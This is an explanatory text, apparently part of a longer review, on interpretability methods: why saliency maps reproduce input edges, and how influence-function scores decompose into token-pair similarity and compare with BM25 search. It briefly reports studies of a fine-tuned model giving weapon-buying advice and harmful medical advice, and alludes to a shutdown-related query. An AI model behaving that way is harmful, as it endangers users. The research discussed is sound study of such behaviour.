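| Active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

In the gradient row, the dark and bright areas have the same value, and only the four pixels around the step stand out. Guided backpropagation would give the same row, because the final operation sends +1 back to every unit, leaving no negative values to discard.

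The outline depends on the filter. If the strip went from bright to dark instead, every unit would stay active and this filter would mark nothing. A filter with only positive weights would mark neither kind of step. Adebayo and colleagues' argument therefore explains how edges can appear in a map without learning, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Adebayo and colleagues' result is compatible with the theorem by Nie and colleagues that the gradient of a random network is noise, because the two analyses use different final layers. Adebayo and colleagues add up the outputs of one filter with equal weight. Nie and colleagues give the final layer random weights of both signs, which scramble the contributions of many filters.

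### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient entry by its pixel's value. In the last row of the table, this reintroduces the strip's brightness, so the flat areas now differ by a factor of five, as they do in the picture.

The same happens when the gradient consists of random numbers and so contains no information. The absolute value at each pixel is then the pixel's brightness times the size of a random number, so on average the map is proportional to the image. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors and found that the structure of the input dominated the result. The effect was strongest for images with many zeros, such as handwritten digits on a black background, because every background pixel gets zero whatever the network has learned.

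Integrated gradients has a similar factor, x − x′, as its formula shows:

(x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∇F(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here ∇F is the gradient of the model F, and α runs from 0 at the reference input x′ to 1 at the input x. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) argues that integrated gradients and gradient times input fail image sanity checks because they use this kind of multiplier, which doesn't depend on the model's parameters.

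For a linear model f(x) = w · x, the gradient is w everywhere on the line, so the integral is w and the attributions are (x − x′) × w. They add up to f(x) − f(x′), as the method requires. With a black reference, x′ is zero, so the attributions equal gradient times input. Adebayo and colleagues print w/2 instead of w because they include an extra factor of α in the integral. With w = (2, −1), x = (3, 4) and a black reference, the model's output is 2. The correct attributions are 6 and −4, which add up to 2, while the printed formula gives 3 and −2, which add up to 1. The error doesn't affect their argument, since halving every value leaves the picture the same.

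Defenders of these methods can reply that the multiplier is deliberate. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, while the product estimates how much the pixel contributed compared with the reference, so a pixel equal to the reference contributes nothing by definition. This is a reasonable defence of the sum of the attributions, but it doesn't make the map more informative. If a network recognises a black cat by its colour, a map with a black reference gives the blackest fur a score of zero.

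### Products of non-negative matrices

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this until it reaches the pixels. Each unit's share depends on how much it contributed to the unit above. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2 and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2. The basic rule gives the inputs relevances of 3, 1 and −2. A popular variant, the z⁺ rule, ignores negative contributions and divides the 2 in proportion to the rest, which gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

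On ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to a unit's sum), the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) identified a different problem with the z⁺ rule. Under this rule, each backward step multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices quickly approaches a matrix of rank 1, which sends every vector in the same direction.

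Suppose that every layer multiplies by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and that the backward pass starts from (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for another.

| Layers | First class | Second class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.800 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. After three layers, it is hard to tell which class the pass started from. Only the vector's size can still carry information about the later layers. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the usual rescaling of the map removes this information too. The map still depends on the image and on the earlier layers.

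Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If the first row is (2, −1) instead, the matrix turns both vectors by the same angle, so they stay at right angles however many layers follow. Convergence also requires the layers to mix their inputs. A matrix that only copies each input to one output has no negative entries, but it keeps the two classes apart at every layer.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested eight methods with modified backward rules, including LRP, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet. Only DeepLIFT's maps depended on the later layers. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes both positive and negative contributions back, so the result about non-negative matrices doesn't apply to it. But on ReLU networks without bias terms, one version of DeepLIFT with a reference of zero equals gradient times input, so the input image appears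 in its maps.

Zheng and colleagues object that non-negative matrices can't be the whole explanation, because guided backpropagation behaves much like LRP even though its matrices contain negative entries. They argue that both methods discard terms that would pull the result away from the input. As evidence, they show that setting most of the upper layers' weights to zero removed much of the maps' content, whereas random weights had left the maps nearly unchanged. This experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two theories, because removing most of the weights also removes most of the mixing that convergence to rank 1 requires.

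LRP's theoretical defence, the Deep Taylor Decomposition, justifies the division at each layer by approximating the layer around a chosen comparison point. Sixt and Landgraf found that if these points stay constant for small changes in the layer's input, the method is equivalent to gradient times input. If the points may vary with the input, a suitable choice of them can justify any explanation, so the theory then gives no reason to trust a particular one.

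### The limits of proofs about random and toy networks

A proof about random weights shows that a method can draw a convincing picture without any learning, but not that learning leaves the picture unchanged. Guided backpropagation reproduces nearly every detail of a photograph on a random VGG-16 but loses much of the background on a trained one. Its map of the trained network looks very similar to the output of a simple edge filter, except that the filter also marks background edges. The difference comes from the trained convolutional layers, so the map contains some information about the model. It could help show which parts of a picture those layers respond to, but it would be of little use in explaining why the network classified the picture as "tabby" rather than another class.

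Zheng and colleagues used this remaining information by feeding guided backpropagation maps back into a trained classifier as if they were images. When the classifier's decision stayed much the same, its original answer was more likely to be right. This suggests the maps can help predict errors, though an edge-filtered copy of each image might do the same and would be a natural control.

Good behaviour on a toy model also proves little. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, and noise accurately describes a network with random weights, but neither fact shows that the gradient marks the relevant pixels in a trained deep network. Sixt and Landgraf cite Shah and colleagues (2021), who proved for one dataset that the size of the gradient doesn't correspond to the relevant features.

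The proofs also depend on the architecture. Nie and colleagues assume ReLUs and filters that each cover only a small patch of the input, and most current language models have neither. Applying these arguments to a saliency map over words would require deriving them again for language models.

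## Working out on paper what an influence score computes

The algebra behind influence scores applies directly to language models, unlike the proofs about saliency maps, because it needs only linear layers, which hold nearly all of a language model's weights. It shows that an influence score is a sum over pairs of tokens, much like a word-overlap score, and it shows where the model's learning enters that sum.

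### From retraining to a product of gradients

Influence functions come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. Suppose training has reached the lowest point of the average loss, and a tester then gives one training document d slightly more weight. The document's gradient g(d) moves the parameters away from that point by an amount that depends on the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. To a first approximation, the shift is proportional to −H⁻¹g(d).

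The query q is a prompt together with the model's answer. Its loss changes by the dot product of its own gradient g(q) with this shift. Flipping the sign, so that helpful documents score above zero, gives the influence score:

score(q, d) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

With a single parameter, g(q), g(d) and the curvature are ordinary numbers. If g(q) is 3, g(d) is 2 and the curvature is 4, the score is 3 × 2 / 4 = 1.5. If the curvature is 1, the score is 6, because the parameter moves further when the loss is flatter.

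For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion billion entries, so practical methods replace it with something smaller.

- The gradient dot product leaves H out and uses g(q) · g(d). TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up this product over several saved stages of training, multiplied each time by the learning rate.
- TRAK (Park and colleagues, 2023) compresses the gradients with a random projection and estimates H from the products of the compressed gradients' entries.
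- K-FAC treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.
- EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each of them separately.

Training rarely stops at an exact minimum, so H may have no usable inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a related matrix with no negative eigenvalues and add a constant, called damping, to its diagonal. As the damping increases, the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product.

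### A sum over pairs of tokens

A linear layer multiplies its input activations by a weight matrix. The backward pass computes an error signal for each token at the layer's output, which lists how the loss would change if each output changed slightly. For one token, the gradient of the weight from input j to output i is activation j times error i. Yu and colleagues write the layer's whole gradient as the sum of these products over all tokens.

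Let aₛ and eₛ be the activations and error signal at token s of the query, and a′ₜ and e′ₜ those at token t of the document. Multiplying out the two sums gives:

g(q) · g(d) = Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ · a′ₜ) (eₛ · e′ₜ)

A pair of tokens therefore adds to the score only if the layer receives similar inputs at both tokens and the gradients of the loss with respect to its outputs point in similar directions. The score for the whole network is the sum of its layers' scores.

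A plain count of shared words is the same double sum, with 1 for every matching pair and 0 for everything else.

The match is closest at the embedding layer, the first layer of a language model, which looks up a list of numbers for each token. Its input for each token is a list with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else. The first factor is 1 when the two tokens are the same and 0 when they differ. At this layer, the score is word overlap with each match weighted by the error signals, so two texts that share no tokens score exactly zero.

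The Canberra example from the discussion of BM25 shows what the weighting can do. The distractor about Perth shares "capital" and "Australia" with the query, while the sentence that states the fact shares only "Australia". For this calculation, we leave out the stopwords and assume that each error signal at the embedding layer has two entries.

| Document | Shared word | Error signal in the query | Error signal in the document | Contribution |
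|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra sentence | Australia | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Perth sentence | capital | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Perth sentence | Australia | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 |

The Perth sentence shares more words with the query, and BM25 ranked it first, but its influence score is zero because its error signals are orthogonal to the query's. In a later layer, "capital" and "government" may have similar activations, so that pair can also contribute. If their activations have a dot product of 0.8 and their error signals a dot product of 1, the pair adds 0.8 to the Canberra sentence's score.

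Real models show the same effect. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the shared word "not" contributed to the influence score for a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It contributed 0.34 between "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read". It contributed −0.05 between "I do not like him" and a sentence beginning "She not only started playing the piano", where "not" negates nothing.

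### The same next word at the output layer

The last layer turns the model's final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its error signal is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the token that actually came next. Suppose the vocabulary is three cities, and in the query the model gives Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Perth 0.1. The answer is Canberra, so the error signal is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1).

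| Next word in the document | Predicted probabilities | Error signal | Product with the query's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.33 |
| Canberra | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.012 |
| Perth | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | (0.2, 0.2, −0.4) | −0.06 |

The product is large when both texts continue with the same word and the model was unsure of that word both times. Multiplying it by the similarity of the final activations gives higher scores to documents in which the same word follows a similar context.

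The second document may state the fact as clearly as the first, but the model already gives its last word a high probability, so the document gets a small fraction of the score. This may partly explain why Chang and colleagues found fewer passages stating the fact among the top results for the most common facts. They suggest that the model learns such facts early, which leaves small gradients at the end of training. Yu and colleagues use a loss based on log-odds, which removes the effect of the model's confidence.

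The error signals also make the score sensitive to word order, which BM25 ignores. Grosse and colleagues found that training passages had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. They also found that influential passages in the lowest and highest layers tended to be close to the query's wording, while the more abstract connections came from the middle layers. We would expect this from the algebra, since exact tokens enter the score at both ends of the network.

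Both research groups leave the embedding layer out of their scores, and Grosse and colleagues use only the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately. Yet the top passages for their smaller model shared short strings with the query. This overlap must have come from the activations and error signals of later layers, since the exact-match factor can't have caused it.

Because the formula adds up pairs, many weak matches can produce a high score. Chang and colleagues' model wrongly answered "English" when asked which language "Présent" is in. The third-ranked passage for this answer was a web notice repeating that an entry "is only available in" various languages, nearly always including English.

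### What the inverse Hessian changes

Under K-FAC, the contribution of each pair becomes:

(aₛᵀ A⁻¹ a′ₜ) (eₛᵀ S⁻¹ e′ₜ)

A averages the products of pairs of the layer's input activations over the training data, and S does the same for its error signals. Dividing by them shrinks directions that are large for nearly every token. Suppose a layer has two inputs whose average squares are 100 and 1. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a dot product of 100 − 1 = 99, so they look very similar. Dividing the two terms of the dot product by 100 and 1 gives 1 and −1, which sum to 0.

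At the embedding layer, A would contain the frequency of each token. A match on a word that makes up 5% of the text would be multiplied by 20, and a match on one that makes up 0.001% by 100,000. BM25 also gives rare words more weight, but its weight rises much less steeply, with the logarithm of rarity. Damping would limit how large the multiplier gets.

The correction can therefore make a ranking look more like a keyword search. Grosse and colleagues ranked 100,000 passages for the statement that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index. With EK-FAC, 36 of the top 50 contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation". With the plain dot product, only 10 did, and the top passage was a glossary of terms for damaged cars. This is a single query on the smaller model, but EK-FAC, whose ranking looked more like a keyword search, also came closer to the quantity that both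 methods estimate.

Curvature from the training data doesn't remove everything the queries have in common. Chang and colleagues still retrieved many passages that resembled the template of their questions. When they also computed curvature from the questions, which shrinks the template's directions, a sentence stating the fact reached the top ten for 49.6% of the questions, up from 40.6%.

### Gradient size and RelatIF

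The size of a document's gradient can dominate its score, so the same documents may rank highest for almost any query. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) found that the top-ranked examples were often outliers or mislabelled, and such examples have large gradients because the model predicts them badly. It listed the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.511.

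Their remedy, relative influence, divides the score by the document's overall effect on the model. It comes in two versions:

score(q, d) / ‖H⁻¹g(d)‖

score(q, d) / √score(d, d)

The first method divides the score by how far the document moves the parameters. The second divides it by the square root of the document's influence on itself, which reflects how much the document changes the model's predictions in general. Both turn the score into a kind of cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. With RelatIF, the same lists contained about 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.928.

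If an outlier really does affect every prediction, though, dividing by its size hides a true influence. Barshan and colleagues accept that someone debugging a model may want to see such examples, and recommend RelatIF for explaining single predictions to users. Size is probably more informative in some models than in others. Chang and colleagues found that their unscaled rankings favoured long and irrelevant passages. They trained their model for one more step on each of the top ten passages separately. This raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.04 percentage points when the ranking was unscaled and 1.95 points when every gradient was scaled to the same length, so size was mostly noise in their model.

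A list that hardly changes from query to query gives little information about any one answer. It still depends on the model, though, because what the model failed to learn partly determines which examples have large gradients.

### The advantage of very short texts

Scaling every token's gradient to the same length introduces its own bias, toward short texts. Suppose each token's gradient has length 1 and they are all orthogonal. A text of n tokens then has a gradient of length √n. If one token matches the query perfectly, the cosine similarity between the text and the query is 1/√n, which is 0.5 for a text of four tokens and 0.05 for one of 400.

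Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, saw this in a model they trained on Wikipedia. Among the ten sentences with the highest influence on each factual answer, 22% were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these named one of the right entities without stating any fact about it. The researchers attribute the fragments' high influence to the scaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. BM25's length correction has a similar effect, so a shared preference for short texts is weak evidence that an influence method matches words.

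### Which layer to use

Many researchers have used only the last layer's weights to save computation. Yeh and colleagues argue that this is a poor choice for text classifiers. Last-layer activations are similar for most examples, so the first factor of the formula is large for nearly every pair. In a small news classifier, the average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last. Large positive and negative scores then cancel out across the training set, making it hard to tell which examples mattered.

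Bias terms are an extreme case because their input is always 1, so every pair of examples counts as a perfect match. The classifier had only 102 bias terms among some 21,000 parameters, and they barely changed during training, yet they contributed more to the total size of the gradients than all the weights combined.

Yeh and colleagues compared layers by removing the training examples that most supported a prediction, retraining, and measuring the change in the correct class's probability. As a control, they replaced last-layer activation similarity with TF-IDF similarity and kept the output errors. The embedding-layer scores below use only the ten tokens with the largest gradients in each text, and more negative scores are better.

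| Task | Embedding layer | Last layer | TF-IDF with output errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | −0.099 | −0.013 | −0.067 |
| News topics | −0.174 | −0.021 | −0.090 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | −0.198 | 0.006 | −0.004 |

On the first two tasks, word overlap did better than the learned activations it replaced. On the third, where a single negation can reverse the label, neither worked. The embedding-layer score also depends on word overlap, so its lead over TF-IDF must come largely from weighting each match by its own error signals.

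This score can connect even texts that share no words, because such models add the same start and end markers to every text, and the gradients at these markers reflect the whole sentence. When Yeh and colleagues restricted the search to comments with very little overlap, the embedding layer still beat the last one, with scores of −0.018 and −0.006 respectively. The advantage vanished when they left out the markers and other common tokens. For this test they had to freeze the embeddings during training, because otherwise removing examples had no effect with any method.

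They limit their criticism of the last layer to models trained as a whole to produce a single classification. The last layer may be more informative in a language model, because the output layer distinguishes tens of thousands of tokens, while a classifier with two labels has very few possible error signals.

### Scoring a concept in place of the wording

The query's loss covers every token of the answer, including tokens unrelated to the behaviour under investigation. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces this loss with the activation of a concept. It uses the gradient of v · a(q), where v is a direction in one layer that represents a trait such as malice, and a(q) is that layer's activations on the query.

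In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and mentioned identity checks and privacy. The ordinary influence score favoured training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food. The concept score favoured texts about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Changing the query in this way removes only part of the similarity. Layers above the chosen one drop out, so the output layer's preference for the same next word no longer enters directly. In the layers below, v changes the query's error signals but leaves the similarity of activations in place. At the embedding layer, two texts without a common token would still score zero. Kowal and colleagues' own derivation, which leaves out the Hessian, shows the same thing:

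score = vᵀ M ∇L(d)

Here ∇L(d) is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to the layer's activations. The matrix M measures how much a parameter change that moves the activations on one text also moves them on the other. Setting M to the identity removes the query. The vector filter simplifies the score further, ranking documents by v · a(d), the similarity between a document's activations and the concept. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method.

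The vector filter is the natural control because it uses the same v without the gradients. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice, then filtered the data and retrained. The full method removed the bad behaviour best on all four. The vector filter did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed on mistaken solutions to maths problems.

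On a real collection of assistant conversations, the vector filter did best overall. Training on the 5% of the data it ranked safest gave the same capability score as training on the full dataset and lowered the harmfulness score from about 2.3 to 0.8. The gradients therefore seem to help mainly when the link between the data and the behaviour is indirect. The comparison with ordinary influence functions is less fair, because v gives the concept methods information about the trait that a single query may lack.

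### What is similarity by construction and what depends on learning

Suppose an untrained language model gives every token the same probability. The product of two output errors is then almost exactly 1 if the next tokens are the same and almost 0 if they differ. So even before training, the influence score favours documents whose next tokens match the query's.

| Part of the score | Set by the formula | Dependent on learning |
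|---|---|---|
| Input similarity at the embedding layer | 1 for the same token, 0 otherwise | Nothing |
| Input similarity in later layers | A dot product of activations | Which words and contexts have similar activations |
| Error signals at the output layer | A preference for the same next token | How confident the model is, and in which alternatives |
| Error signals in earlier layers | A dot product of gradients | How the layers above use each token |
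| Inverse Hessian | Less weight for common directions | Which directions are common, except at the embedding layer, where only word frequency matters |
| Gradient size | More weight for long texts | Which texts the model predicts badly |

The formula doesn't determine how much each part contributes in a given model. Schoenegger and Roth found low agreement overall between gradient-based and word-overlap scores, so the learned parts can evidently outweigh the built-in matching. When a ranking consists of keyword matches, a tester could recompute it with an untrained copy of the model. Matches that stay at the top depend little on what the model learned.

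## Comparing influence rankings with text search

A tester can learn more about how much an influence ranking depends on shared words by running the influence method and a text search on the same query and comparing the two lists. The formula for the influence score does not show this for a particular model. Early comparisons scored each list against documents that researchers had labelled as correct. More recent ones compare the lists with each other, which requires a measure of agreement but no labels.

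### Tracing stated facts

Akyürek and colleagues built the first quantitative benchmark for this. They took sentences from Wikipedia summaries, annotated with the facts each one states, and hid the subject or object of a fact to make fill-in-the-blank exercises. They then fine-tuned the language model mT5 on these exercises. Each query was a fill-in-the-blank template sentence about one of the same facts. A training sentence counted as a correct result for a query if its annotations included that fact. They kept only the queries that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, so it had probably learned the answers from the training sentences.

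BM25 scored highest on this test. The gradient method had a mean reciprocal rank of 62.4 with pretraining checkpoints but only 48.6 with fine-tuning checkpoints, even though the model learned the facts during fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this partly to saturation, meaning that gradients become small once the model has nearly learned a fact.

On the invented facts with varied spellings, the gradient method scored a perfect 100 and BM25 scored 87.7. Of the gradient method's top ten sentences, 99.5% were correct, compared with 52.0% of BM25's. The new test both removed saturation and reduced word overlap, so it doesn't show which of the two had held the gradient method back.

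The labels on the real facts also favor a search engine, because they mark sentences that state a fact, which aren't always the sentences the model learned it from. As Akyürek and colleagues point out, a model can learn from "Obama was born in Honolulu" that he was born in Hawaii, but the annotations mostly miss such indirect evidence. A sentence that does state the fact may have added nothing if the model had already learned it from others. A search engine could therefore get a perfect score on this test without revealing anything about the model.

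### Keywords in small models, themes in large ones

Grosse and colleagues give several examples like the shutdown one in the introduction, where a small model's top passages shared words with the query and a large model's shared its theme. In another, an AI assistant rejects a deal between its "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules because it would encourage "a race to the bottom". For the 810-million-parameter model, a highly influential passage was a comment about parody and misinformation that happens to contain this phrase. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage discussed how to design an AI agent's objectives so that it avoids causing damage.

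Even for large models, though, influential passages sometimes share the wording of the statement being explained. For the statement that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, an influential passage for the large model contained almost the same sentence. A good explanation should often include such passages, since the best evidence for a simple fact is usually text that states it.

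The researchers read these examples by eye, and their selection rule may have hidden some keyword matches. Passages whose influence came from only a few tokens often looked irrelevant to them, so they marked these as spurious and normally showed the highest-ranked passage that remained. A match on one rare word would also tend to draw its influence from only a few tokens. The researchers applied the rule to models of every size, and they leave open whether such passages reflect errors or real influence.

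*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) uses counts instead of such impressions. The researchers used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for 5 million pretraining documents on two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 maths problems, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 step by step or finding the slope of a line. The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents.

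They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the maths problems, they almost never found it, even when it occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The documents were a random sample of the pretraining data, so the sources of some facts were probably missing, and the factual percentages are hard to interpret on their own.

A document that influenced one maths problem usually had a similar influence on others of the same type, whereas the influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to the next. For most of the slope problems, the top 100 documents included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures instead of retrieving answers. A keyword search for the numbers in a problem would be unlikely to find these documents.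 But BM25 would also give problems of one type similar rankings, because they share phrases such as "Think step-by-step". Running BM25 on the same problems would show how much of the similarity in influence comes from wording.

### A different winner for each task

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares influence methods with BM25 on several tasks. One task repeats the fact-tracing test with newer models, using 285 queries, ten supporting sentences for each query, and 5,000 irrelevant sentences.

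In another task, the researchers planted false facts. They chose 20 pairs of entities and replaced the first with the second in half of the training examples that had the first as their answer. For instance, one altered example gave Canada as the origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese. Some models then answered "Canada" when asked where Pietro Ferrero died, although he died in Italy. The altered examples caused this mistake, but the one about cheese shares almost no words with this question and answer except "Canada". The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, gave the planted type of wrong answer to 43.6% of test questions, compared with 1.9% without the altered examples.

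The remaining tasks in the table use each method to choose training data, then train a model on that data and measure the model's accuracy. The gradient method is cosine similarity, which compares gradients after scaling them to the same length.

| Task | Measure | BM25 | Gradient cosine | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated facts, Llama 3.2 1B | Correct examples found in the top 50 | 85.8% | 12.9% | – |
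| Planted false facts, Llama 3.2 1B | Correct examples found in the top 50 | 23.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Pretraining data, after 10,000 steps | Average accuracy on seven tests | 47.5% | 47.6% | 46.7% |
| Pretraining data, after 30,000 steps | Average accuracy on seven tests | 50.3% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuning data for general knowledge | Accuracy | 59.5% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning data for school maths | Accuracy | 60.2% | 57.8% | 59.6% |
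| Fine-tuning data for hard reasoning tasks | Accuracy | 62.5% | 65.5% | 65.6% |

For pretraining data, the two methods are effectively tied, because retraining with a different random seed can change the average by 0.1 points. The gradient method needed about 11 times as much computation. For fine-tuning data, neither method reliably beat a random choice, so these results are weak evidence about which is better at finding useful examples.

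The comparison also depends on the gradient method. On the planted facts with the 8-billion-parameter model, the plain gradient dot product found 22.6% of the altered examples, fewer than BM25's 31.3%, while cosine similarity found 62.6%.

Jiao and colleagues regard the older fact-tracing test as biased towards word overlap and their own as fairer. The planted facts give a better idea of what caused an answer, but the researchers designed them to avoid word overlap between question and source. Real sources often share words with the questions they answer, so BM25 may do better in practice than it did on the planted facts.

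### Measures of agreement

Without labels, a tester can only measure how similar two rankings are. Top-k overlap is the share of the first k documents that the rankings have in common. Two unrelated rankings of N documents have an average overlap of k/N.

Spearman's correlation compares each document's position in the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's tau uses the same scale but is based on pairs of documents. If the rankings put a share s of all pairs in the same order, tau is 2s − 1.

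Rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced in 2010, averages the top-k overlap over every depth and gives the top more weight:

RBO = (1 − p) · (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

Here Aₖ is the top-k overlap, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the weights fall.

Suppose BM25 ranks six documents in the order A B C D E F. One influence method returns A B C F E D, which differs only in the lower half. Another returns C B A D E F, which differs only in the upper half.

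| Measure | A B C F E D | C B A D E F |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap | 100% | 0% |
| Top-3 overlap | 100% | 100% |
| Pairs in the same order | 80% | 80% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

Someone who reads only the first few documents would find the two methods very different, but both correlations are the same. This problem is worse in long lists, because a document at the very top of both rankings adds only about 3/N to Spearman's correlation, where N is the number of documents. If two rankings of 100,000 documents had the same top 100 and were otherwise unrelated, their correlation would be only about 0.003. Partly for this reason, Anders and colleagues rejected Spearman's correlation and used top-k overlap and rank-biased overlap instead.

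Using text search to shortlist passages can inflate its overlap with the influence ranking. Grosse and colleagues sometimes saved computation by scoring only the 10,000 passages that a variant of BM25 ranked highest, and they warn that this significantly biases the results. In a collection of 10 million passages, two unrelated rankings share 0.001% of their top 100 on average. If one ranking is limited to the other's top 10,000 but orders them in an unrelated way, the expected overlap rises to 1%.

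### One hundred prompts on six models

Anders and colleagues avoided shortlists by computing BM25 and influence scores for every document in a random sample of 100,000 from a large collection of web text. They wrote 100 prompts with the help of a language model, such as "To open the locked door, you'll need", and had six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters complete them. They used each prompt and its completion together as the query for both scores.

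The 11% overlap mentioned in the introduction is the average for OLMo2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. About 11 of the top 100 documents appeared in both rankings, whereas two random selections of 100 from 100,000 documents would share a tenth of a document on average.

Agreement varied widely between prompts, which the average doesn't show. The top three documents matched closely for "Renewable energy sources include", but the lists had no resemblance for "If you look closely, you will notice". This may be because the second prompt has few words that point to a topic. The researchers didn't sort their prompts by subject, so they can't say which kinds of prompt lead to high agreement.

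BM25's top documents also ranked high by influence more often than the most influential documents ranked high by BM25. Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were in the influence function's top 1,000, while 28% of the influence function's top 100 were in BM25's top 1,000. When the cutoff was 20,000 instead of 1,000, the figures were about 80% and 65%. This fits the algebra, in which an influence score depends partly on matching words and partly on similar activations. A document with many matching words often scores well on both measures, but a document that is influential for other reasons can rank almost anywhere in BM25's list.

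Anders and colleagues suggest using this asymmetry to save computation by retrieving candidates with BM25 and reordering them by influence. But by their own numbers, a shortlist of BM25's top 1,000 would omit 72 of the 100 most influential documents, and even a shortlist of 20,000 would omit about 35. Such a system could still give good results for someone who wants related documents, but it would miss much of what only the influence function can find.

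The overlap with BM25 was only 1% when the researchers used the plain gradient dot product, but rose to 11% when they included the inverse Hessian through EK-FAC. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC is the more accurate of the two estimates, so a tester who treated closeness to BM25 as a defect would have picked the worse one. Part of the increase may come from the extra weight that the inverse Hessian gives to rare words, but that weighting is part of the quantity being estimated.

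### Twelve methods on fine-tuned models

Schoenegger and Roth found much weaker links between gradients and word overlap. They compared 12 methods, of which four use gradients, three use the model's activations, two use outside embeddings and three use word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets, which covered general instructions, maths, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they applied the methods to 1,000 random training documents.

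Methods that used different kinds of information had low rank correlations with each other, and this hardly changed between models. The correlations were considerably lower than those Pezeshkpour and colleagues reported in 2021 for an older type of model.

For the pairwise test, Schoenegger and Roth drew 2,000 random pairs of documents for each query and trained a small classifier to predict which document one method ranks higher from the difference between another method's scores. They argue that two methods can agree on such pairs even if their full rankings are hardly correlated, and they report that this happens with plain gradients and their curvature-corrected method.

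High accuracy with an average Kendall's tau near zero suggests that the two methods' rankings are positively correlated for some queries and negatively correlated for others. For a single query, the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order determines tau. But the classifier can also learn that one method reverses the other's order, and it can then predict a perfectly reversed ranking with perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 75% therefore corresponds to a tau of about 0.5 or about −0.5. If the sign does vary by query, high accuracy would be a poor reason to use one method in place of the other, unless the user knows which queries need reversing.

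By the same conversion, the accuracy of at most 65% for gradients and word overlap corresponds to a tau of at most about 0.3 in either direction.

### Why the two studies differ

Much of the apparent conflict may come from the choice of gradient method. Three of the four gradient methods that Schoenegger and Roth compared leave out curvature, and the fourth uses an approximation that takes less compute than EK-FAC. Anders and colleagues also found an overlap of only 1% when they used plain gradients.

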